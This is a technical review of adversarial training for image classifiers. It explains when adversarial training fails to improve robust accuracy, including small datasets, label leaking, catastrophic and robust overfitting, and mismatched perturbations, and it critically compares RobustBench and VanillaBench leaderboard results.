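Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat and greatly increases robust accuracy. In some experiments the gain in robust accuracy shrinks or disappears, and a few adversarially trained networks are less accurate under attack than plain ones. The causes include very small training sets, single-step training attacks, training for too long, and test perturbations that differ in kind or size from those used in training.

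### Small training sets and attacks on the object itself

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto random backgrounds. Their attack brightens or darkens the bird by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaves the background unchanged. The attacker chooses only one number, so trying 65 brightness levels comes close to finding the worst case, and gradient masking can't distort the test.

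The network was a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. With only 20 training images, adversarial training against this attack gave a robust error of 33.5%, compared with 29.1% for plain training. Both figures are averages over several runs with early stopping, which selects the version of the network from the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out images. Early stopping narrowed the gap between the two methods but didn't eliminate it.

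To explain the result, Clarysse and colleagues split the robust error into two parts:

robust error ≤ standard error + susceptibility

The standard error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Susceptibility is the share of images whose predicted class the attack can change, whether or not the original prediction was right. If a network misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images and the attack can change its prediction on 15, of which 5 were already wrong, the robust error is 30%. Standard error and susceptibility add up to 35% because those 5 images are counted twice. The boundary error in TRADES avoids this overlap by counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

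With 20 bird images, training on larger perturbations lowered susceptibility slightly but raised the standard error more. With more images, the fall in susceptibility became much larger than the rise in standard error. Adversarial training had the lower robust error with more than about 200 images. For an attack that adds motion blur to the bird, it hurt slightly with 20 images but helped with 50.

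A second experiment used 500 CIFAR-10 images and an attack that blacks out a square of two by two pixels. All figures are percentages:

| Network | Standard error, plain | Standard error, adversarial | Susceptibility, plain | Susceptibility, adversarial | Robust error, plain | Robust error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 44 | 52 | 50 | 40 | 64 | 66 |
| ResNet-50 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 45 | 62 | 68 |
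| VGG-11 | 40 | 48 | 43 | 34 | 55 | 63 |
| VGG-16 | 41 | 50 | 48 | 42 | 60 | 65 |

Adversarial training raised the robust error of all four networks by 2 to 8 points. Changes in standard error and susceptibility don't fully account for this. In VGG-11, susceptibility fell by 9 points and standard error rose by only 8, yet robust error rose by 8 because the share of images that were both susceptible to the attack and already misclassified fell from 28% to 19%.

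The tuning may also have favoured plain training. Each plain network had its own learning rate and weight decay, while all four adversarially trained networks shared one pair of settings, with a weight decay at least 100 times smaller. For each sample size, Clarysse and colleagues also used the same randomly selected images in every run, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the result depends on which 500 images they drew.

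They proved that the effect can occur in a linear classifier. In their model, one useful feature equals +6 for one class and −6 for the other. The other 999 features are noise with standard deviation 1. The attacker can change only the useful feature, and by at most 4, so its sign never changes. A classifier that used this feature alone would therefore make no errors, even under attack.

With 50 training examples in 1,000 dimensions, however, the noise features can also separate the two classes in the training set, purely by chance. The margin they provide, γ, is about √(999/50), or 4.5. The classifier with the widest overall margin weights the useful feature and the noise in the ratio 6 to 4.5. Training with perturbations of size ε moves the useful feature closer to zero and changes this ratio to (6 − ε) to 4.5. The robust error at a test size of 4 is then

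Φ( −(6 − ε)(6 − 4)/γ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For plain training, with ε = 0, this gives about 0.4%. For adversarial training with ε = 4, it gives about 19%. The attack made the useful feature look less useful, so the classifier relied more on noise. The theorem covers training sets with fewer examples than there are noise features. In this range, a larger training perturbation always raises the robust error.

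Tsipras and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about small training sets in their artificial task, because their attack overwrote the weak, noisy features and left the strong one usable. The effect of adversarial training therefore depends as much on which features the attack damages as on the number of images. Clarysse and colleagues claim the harmful effect only for visible perturbations that concentrate on the object to be recognised, not for the usual l-infinity perturbations of 8/255.

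More training data is the clearest remedy. On the 500 CIFAR-10 images, strengthening the training attack with a more thorough search for the most damaging square lowered susceptibility further but raised the standard error by more, so the robust error increased.

### Label leaking

The problem with single-step training is that its training attack is weak. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet with batches that were half clean images and half FGSM examples. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean test images but 88.7% of FGSM examples with a perturbation of 8 grey levels.

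They call the cause "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label. This is clearest in logistic regression, where the FGSM perturbation is −εy·sign(w) and has only two forms, one for each class. A more flexible classifier that learned to recognise these two patterns could predict the label from the perturbation without using the rest of the image.

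Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. They re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3. Label leaking therefore had little effect on that network's 17.9% error at ε = 0.25.

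On ImageNet, the effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. Replacing FGSM in both training and testing with a single step towards the class the network considered least likely gave 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 73.4% at a perturbation size of 8. Attacks that used the network's predicted label instead of the true one worked poorly for training, giving 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at size 8, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training.

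Removing the leak did not make the network robust to multi-step attacks. This table compares it with a network trained on clean images only, at a perturbation size of 8:

| Attack | Clean training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Several steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Several FGSM steps | 26.4% | 23.5% |

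Adversarial training leads by 47 points in the first row and about 1 point in the second, but the network without it is ahead in the third. Inception v3 uses dropout by default, so these figures compare dropout alone with dropout plus adversarial training. In the adversarially trained network, switching off dropout, label smoothing (which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels) or both raised accuracy on perturbed images by 1 to 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.5 points.

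### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also seem to work for several epochs and then fail abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, produced it in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used FGSM with a random start and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The best epoch in this table is the one with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD:

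| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, best epoch | 54.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% | 12.6% |
| FGSM training, final epoch | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM training with a penalty on outlying weights, final epoch | 74.8% | 46.8% | 36.2% | 15.7% |

The network in the second row looks like the best of the three on clean and FGSM accuracy alone, but it misclassifies every image perturbed with PGD. All three runs without the penalty ended this way.

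Zhao and colleagues explain the failure by comparing it to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern, called a trigger, in some training images so that the network gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain weak triggers, one for each class. The network learns a separate pathway that recognises the triggers and keeps its ordinary pathway for the content of the image. It can then classify both clean images and FGSM examples well without learning to resist other perturbations. Label leaking is similar in that the network also learns something about how the attack makes its perturbations.

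To test the trigger explanation, they computed a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised the network when a new perturbation resembled the average for its class. With this penalty, training remained stable, and the final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 34.0%. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a penalty on the perturbations could stabilise training for other reasons.

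Some of their other measurements fit the trigger explanation less well. After the failure, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely in their plots, although triggers should differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues argue that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, whereas a simple trigger would make them more alike. However, the network's predictions on these examples were more uniform.

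The failed networks also had some weights far larger than the average in their layer. The penalty in the last row of the table targets these weights. If m is the average magnitude of the weights in a layer, each weight w adds

exp( |w − m|/m − 10 ) · |w − m|

to the loss, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a weight of 2m, the exponential factor is about 0.0001, so the penalty hardly affects it. For a weight of 12m, the factor is 2.7. Training stayed stable in all three runs with this penalty. An ordinary l2 penalty on all the weights did not prevent the failure, and cutting off large weights left training unstable.

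The penalty's benefit looks smaller under stronger attacks. Accuracy was 36.2% under ten-step PGD but 15.7% under AutoAttack, only 3 points above the best epoch of training without the penalty. The penalty prevents the sudden failure, but single-step training still isn't strong at 16/255.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that before the failure, while the network still seems to be working normally, a few perturbations begin to lower the loss they were meant to raise. Penalising these abnormal examples prevented the failure with little extra computation. Vivek and Babu had earlier seen the same reversal in the average loss on MNIST.

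Step size also matters. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples with random starts and perturbations limited to 8/255. Steps of 10/255 eventually caused catastrophic overfitting, while steps of 7/255 avoided it.

A remedy that works at one perturbation size can fail at another. Teymourian and colleagues list four remedies: random starts, larger random noise, adaptive step sizes, and gradient alignment, which keeps the gradient pointing in similar directions throughout the allowed region. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with a perturbation size of 16/255, networks trained with either random starts or gradient alignment ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. Anyone using single-step training can detect the problem by periodically running PGD on a batch of training images, because the network fails on those images too.

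### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training avoids this sudden failure, but if it goes on for too long, the network becomes worse at resisting the attack it trained against when tested on new images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Running PGD on a training batch can't reveal the decline, because robust accuracy on the training images is still rising.

Their main CIFAR-10 experiment ran for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. The rise in robust error mentioned earlier, from 43.2% to 51.4%, began shortly after the first cut. Over the same epochs the clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. A researcher who watched only clean accuracy would have seen no reason to stop. The same pattern appeared on other data sets, here with l-infinity perturbations:

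| Data set and size | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The error of a published ImageNet network fluctuated by about 9 points in the last epochs of continued training. On CIFAR-10, the final network still classified 48.6% of attacked images correctly, whereas the plain networks of Mądry and colleagues classified less than 4% correctly under a similar attack. Robust overfitting thus reduced the lead of adversarial training but did not come close to removing it.

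But the choice of epoch can decide a comparison between two forms of adversarial training. TRADES's reported robust error of 43.4% looked like a clear improvement on PGD training, but Rice and colleagues got 42.3% by stopping PGD training early, with the same architecture and attack settings. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

The lowest errors in the table are slightly understated because the best epoch was chosen using the test images. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network, a version of ResNet-18, and chose the epoch using 1,000 training images they had set aside. The chosen network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best epoch on the test set. A small validation set is therefore enough for choosing the epoch, provided that the network is tested on attacked versions of its images after each epoch.

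They then tried other remedies on this smaller network. Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. They also trained on 500,000 extra images that a plain network had labelled.

| Method | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| l1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
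| l2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra data | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, the second figure is the error of the network chosen using the validation set. No other method had a lower error at the end of training. Only combining early stopping with extra data clearly improved on early stopping alone.

Rice and colleagues describe the l2 penalty, with its 55.2% error, as their best explicit regulariser, but their table gives a lower error, 53.0%, for the l1 penalty. A second table lists 51.4% for the l2 penalty, which is probably a mistake, because the same row gives a difference of 8.8 points from the lowest error, and that fits 55.2%. Whichever figure is right, penalising the weights did worse than early stopping.

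They did not test dropout, although they mention it as a common way to reduce overfitting. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose networks became more robust when they added dropout to TRADES and to robust self-training. That experiment doesn't show whether dropout prevents the decline late in training or raises accuracy throughout.

Larger networks and smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline either. Doubling the width of the wide network lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8%, but the error still rose to 48.8% by the end of training. Schedules that lowered the learning rate gradually gave smoother curves but a higher error at the best epoch. The paper does not establish the cause, though memorisation of hard training images, which Lee and colleagues later studied, is plausibly part of it.

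A later method shows that a penalty on the weights can help if its strength changes during training. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found that a weak fixed l2 penalty allowed robust overfitting, while a strong one kept the network from fitting the training data. Their method sets the strength at each step to

λ = c · ‖g‖/‖w‖

where g is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the weights, w stands for all the weights, and c is a constant. The penalty changes the weights in proportion to λw, whose length is c‖g‖. With c = 0.022, the pull towards smaller weights is always 2.2% as strong as the pull from the classification loss, so neither can overwhelm the other late in training.

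On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 45.2% to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%, compared with the best fixed penalty they found. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 22.5% to 27.2%. Both methods used early stopping, so these gains are in addition to any from early stopping. The earlier finding that only extra data helps beyond early stopping therefore holds for the methods Rice and colleagues tried, but not for all methods.

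### Perturbations that differ from those used in training

The test perturbations so far have been of the same general kind as the training ones, but even a change in size can matter. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on single-step examples of one fixed size became robust only at that size, so they drew a random size between 0 and 16 grey levels for each image.

Their results also allow a rough comparison across norms. One network trained on steps with a limited l2 length. Another trained on the gradient itself, scaled so that only the most influential colour value changed by the full amount. The test attack was a single sign step towards the least likely class, which changes every value by the stated number of grey levels:

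| Training | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| l2 steps | 44.0% | 33.2% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Scaled gradient steps | 52.2% | 39.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| The same sign step as in the test | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |

The network trained on l2 steps led the cleanly trained network by 13 points at perturbation size 2 but trailed it by 7 points at size 16. The comparison is only approximate because the two middle networks had trained for 90,000 steps and the other two for about 150,000. All four used the default Inception settings, which include dropout.

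The l2 steps were probably far too small to prepare the network for the test. An Inception v3 input has about 268,000 colour values, so an l2 step of length 16 grey levels, spread evenly, changes each value by only 0.03, while the sign step in the last column of the table changes each value by 16. The failure therefore reflects the difference in step size as much as the difference in norm.

The earlier MNIST results are mixed for other norms. Training against l-infinity perturbations made Mądry and colleagues' network somewhat more robust to l2 attacks, but FGSM training made Galloway and colleagues' logistic regression more vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels.

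Training on noise protected against attacks no better on ImageNet than it had on MNIST. Networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained on random perturbations were 2 to 5 points less accurate under FGSM than a network trained on clean images. The reverse question is whether training against attacks protects against noise, blur, fog and other common corruptions, which are not designed to fool a particular network.

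The linear classifier suggests that the answer depends on the corruption. Random noise enters the score through every weight, so a network that has learned to ignore many weakly informative pixels also ignores the noise in them. Fog acts differently. It blends the image x with a uniform light grey image c, in some proportion t, and the score becomes

(1 − t) · s(x) + t · s(c)

If t = 0.5, an image with a score of 2 and a grey image with a score of −3 give a foggy image with a score of −0.5, which the classifier gets wrong. With a grey value of 0.8, this fog changes a black pixel by 0.4, about 13 times the usual limit of 8/255. Adversarial training within that limit does not directly restrict the grey image's score, so it could raise, lower or not change a network's accuracy in fog.

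Neither Kurakin et al. nor Clarysse et al. tested this kind of transfer. The motion-blur experiment comes closest, but its adversarially trained networks were trained on the same blur used in the test. Adversarial training helped there with 50 images, which shows that it can protect against a natural corruption when the training attack imitates that corruption. The experiment doesn't show that training on l-infinity perturbations would have the same effect, and it didn't include a comparison with dropout.

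## What public leaderboards show about robust and standard models

Leaderboards let readers compare networks from many research groups under the same attack. In April 2026, the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 listed 98 networks built for robustness and one standard network for reference. The standard network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the top robust network had 93.68% and 73.71%.

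The gap of 1.1 points in clean accuracy may understate how much robustness reduces accuracy, because the top robust network is much larger than the standard one and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The robust network is a WideResNet-94-16, while the standard network is a WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers that are ten times the usual width.

### How RobustBench admits and tests networks

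Croce and colleagues accept only networks that meet three conditions. The gradient with respect to the image must generally be nonzero, which rules out networks that round pixel values to a few levels. The network must always give the same output for the same image, which excludes the defensive dropout of Wang and colleagues but not ordinary dropout, which is off at test time. The network also must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image, because computing gradients through such a procedure is difficult or takes a lot of computation.

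Defences that break these rules often rely on gradient masking. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can also improve robustness. They excluded some defences to keep the measurements reliable.

Each entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, which the researchers can share privately. Croce and colleagues then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

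AutoAttack can still miss errors, so a second column, "best known robust accuracy", gives the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any other accepted attack. For most entries, the two columns differ by less than 0.1 points or not at all. The exceptions show what a fixed set of attacks can miss:

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known | Additional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts |
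| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transfer attack from the network it was built on |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | PGD variants with a substitute gradient |

The original paper on the first network reported 52.4%. Square Attack found many errors that the gradient attacks had missed. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks.

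Researchers add the MeanSparse operator to a network after adversarial training. It replaces a feature with its average value when the two are close. If a feature averages 5.0 and the operator removes deviations of up to 0.5, values of 4.7 and 5.3 both become 5.0, and the gradient there is zero. The additional attack uses the real network for the forward pass but computes gradients with a smoother function in place of the operator. With MeanSparse, the network's corrected accuracy is 73.10%, below the 73.71% it achieves without the operator, so the apparent improvement of 1.6 points came from a weakness in the test.

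### What raised robust accuracy from 44% to 74%

The network from Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench. The record had reached 65.87% by late 2020. A 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues still led the list that Croce and colleagues published with their software in May 2026.

Entries with the same architecture help to separate the causes. These networks are all WideResNet-34-10s trained without extra images:

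| Training method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training | 85.32% | 58.04% |

Better training raised robust accuracy by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 2. New loss functions don't explain all of the robust gain, because Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% robust accuracy with ordinary PGD training and early stopping in a wider network.

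More images helped about as much, and they raised clean accuracy too. The next table compares WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, with WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy:

| Extra training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.29%, 57.14% |
| Real images | 89.48%, 62.76% | 91.10%, 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 87.33%, 60.73% | 88.54%, 64.20% |
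| 100 million synthetic | 87.50%, 63.38% | 88.74%, 66.10% |
| 20 or 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 92.44%, 67.31% | 93.25%, 70.69% |

The first two rows come from one study by Gowal and colleagues. Adding real images to the larger network's training data raised its clean accuracy by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7 points. In the last row, the smaller network was trained on 20 million synthetic images and the larger one on 50 million. Both did better than the same architectures trained on 100 million images from an older generator, so the quality of synthetic images matters as well as their number. Other training settings also changed between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

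In each row with results for both networks, the larger network's robust accuracy is 2.7 to 3.5 points higher. Size helped less without extra images. In the study by Gowal and colleagues, moving from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points.

A more controlled test of the data comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They trained one such network, ViT-B/2, several times and changed only the share of synthetic images in the training data. Using 40-step PGD, they measured these accuracies:

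| Share of synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Synthetic images raised both accuracies by about 17 points. The effect is probably smaller for convolutional networks, which need less data than transformers.

A larger transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, higher than the RobustBench leader on both measures. Wu and colleagues measured this themselves (one of their tables gives 74.94% under AutoAttack), and the network was not on the leaderboard in April or May 2026. They set aside no training images for validation. If they used the test images to choose settings such as the weight of the TRADES penalty, the figure is slightly too high.

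Much of the improvement came from longer training. ViT-L/2 had 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD, so Wu and colleagues used another optimiser, Lion, which raised it to 94.35%. The two optimisers gave nearly the same results in a WideResNet-28-10.

Small networks trained without extra images have benefited much less. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and measured 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% under AutoAttack, close to the 2017 result. Their module, which rescales the network's internal features, raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

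More data and larger networks may not raise robust accuracy to 100%. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work on CIFAR-10 found a plateau near 90%, partly because some perturbed images also fool people.

### Results on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and l2 perturbations

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100. The top model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255. The table has no standard network for comparison. Wu and colleagues report 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy for ViT-L/2, based on their own evaluation.

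On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the top network in Croce and colleagues' list has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 has 76.52% and 0.0%. The top network also has higher clean accuracy, but it is a large transformer. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the list has 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% robust accuracy, so for this architecture, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 12.5 points and raises robust accuracy by about 35.

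The ImageNet tests use 5,000 images. The two highest robust accuracies, 59.68% and 59.56%, differ by six images, so their order means little.

Robust models lose the least clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with an l2 limit of 0.5. The top model has 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.97% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 has 95.16% clean accuracy and 83.68% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the standard network with the same architecture, which has 94.78%. However, the robust network was also trained on millions of synthetic images, and a better-trained standard network might have higher clean accuracy.

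### Fog and other common corruptions

Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks from these leaderboards on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog in a standard set of corruptions. The standard network was 74.4% accurate, while three networks adversarially trained against l-infinity perturbations scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training can therefore make a network much less accurate when a large change, such as fog, affects the whole image.

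On CIFAR-10, adversarial training tends to improve average accuracy across many corruptions, including noise and blur. The standard network averages 73.46%, while the network from Addepalli and colleagues averages 76.78%, although its clean accuracy is 9.5 points lower.

The one adversarially trained network in the ImageNet corruption table doesn't have this advantage. It is a wider version of ResNet-50 and scores 36.09%, compared with 39.48% for a standard ResNet-50. The difference in size probably doesn't explain the lower score.

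### VanillaBench and the measured loss of clean accuracy

In *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, Niklas Bunzel compares the clean accuracy of 186 networks from RobustBench with several standard baselines. The gap for a network m and a baseline r is

Δ = (clean accuracy of m) − (clean accuracy of r)

A gap of −8 means that the robust network correctly classifies eight fewer clean images per 100. The gap does not include robust accuracy, which Bunzel reports separately.

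Most baselines come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. They include the best standard model, the median model, the median of the top ten, and the best model available by the year the robust network was published. Bunzel also matches each robust network with a standard network of the same architecture. If that architecture has no published result, he uses a related one, which he calls a proxy.

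The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Data set and limit | Robust networks | Versus best standard model | Versus matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) |
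| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) |

Comparing networks with the best model of their year hardly changes the first set of gaps, because the best CIFAR models date from 2019 and 2020 and the best ImageNet model from 2022. Comparing them with the median ImageNet model instead of the best one cuts the average loss from 17.9 to 9.5 points.

The averages give old networks as much weight as new ones. The CIFAR-10 l-infinity group includes four networks with robust accuracies below 2% and one with a clean accuracy of 44.73%. The ten most robust networks in this group are on average 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard model, about half the average gap for the whole group.

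### Why the baseline changes the answer

The RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10, with its clean accuracy of 93.68%, shows how much the choice of baseline matters:

| Standard baseline | Clean accuracy | Loss for the RobustBench leader |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 tested by RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.1 points |
| WideResNet-40-8, a proxy for larger networks | 95.34% | 1.7 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 in its original paper | 96.00% | 2.3 points |
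| Median model on Papers with Code | 98.90% | 5.2 points |
| Best model on Papers with Code | 99.50% | 5.8 points |

The best standard model is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to give up some of the best available accuracy for robustness. But the accuracy gap then also includes differences in architecture, training data and tuning. Matching the architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, although even two standard WideResNet-28-10s differ by 1.2 points.

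The choice of standard network can determine whether a robust model has higher or lower clean accuracy than the standard one. The l2-trained WideResNet-28-10 with 95.16% clean accuracy is 0.4 points above the standard network that RobustBench tested but 0.8 points below the one in the original paper.

None of these comparisons with baselines holds the training data fixed. Measuring how much adversarial training lowers the RobustBench leader's clean accuracy would require a standard WideResNet-94-16 trained on the same 300 million synthetic images. If those images also make standard models more accurate, the drop in clean accuracy is larger than the comparison with WideResNet-28-10 suggests.

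### Errors and weak matches in VanillaBench

Proxies account for 94 of the 184 architecture matches, and some are implausible. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, but it has lower clean accuracy than WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16. A proxy that is too weak makes the loss in clean accuracy look too small.

On CIFAR-100, the error instead inflates the accuracy loss. Bunzel reports that a network with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. This is the CIFAR-10 accuracy of WideResNet-40-8, apparently used for the wrong data set. A standard WideResNet-28-10 has 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 points for exact matches is more reliable, although it covers only ten networks.

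Bunzel's group of 30 robust ImageNet networks seems to include a standard network by mistake. Croce and colleagues list 29 robust networks and the standard ResNet-50, and the average clean accuracy of all 30 is 73.12%, the same average Bunzel gives. The mistake would also explain why one network in the group beats its matched baseline by 0.39 points. Leaving out the standard network would make the average accuracy loss only slightly larger.

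Several figure captions contradict the tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the average in the tables is 66.61%. The tables match RobustBench on these points, so the captions are probably wrong.

Bunzel also ranks networks by their AutoAttack scores instead of their best known robust accuracy. As a result, a MeanSparse network comes first in all four groups, although another network is ahead of it in each group after correction:

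| Data set and norm | MeanSparse in VanillaBench | MeanSparse, best known | Leader after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

This mistake affects the ranking but not the clean-accuracy gaps, which don't depend on robust accuracy.

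RobustBench and VanillaBench compare adversarial training with standard training in general. Neither compares networks trained with and without dropout, so their results can't show whether dropout changes accuracy on clean or perturbed inputs. RobustBench describes its reference networks only as "standardly trained", and the baselines in VanillaBench come from many sources with different training methods.
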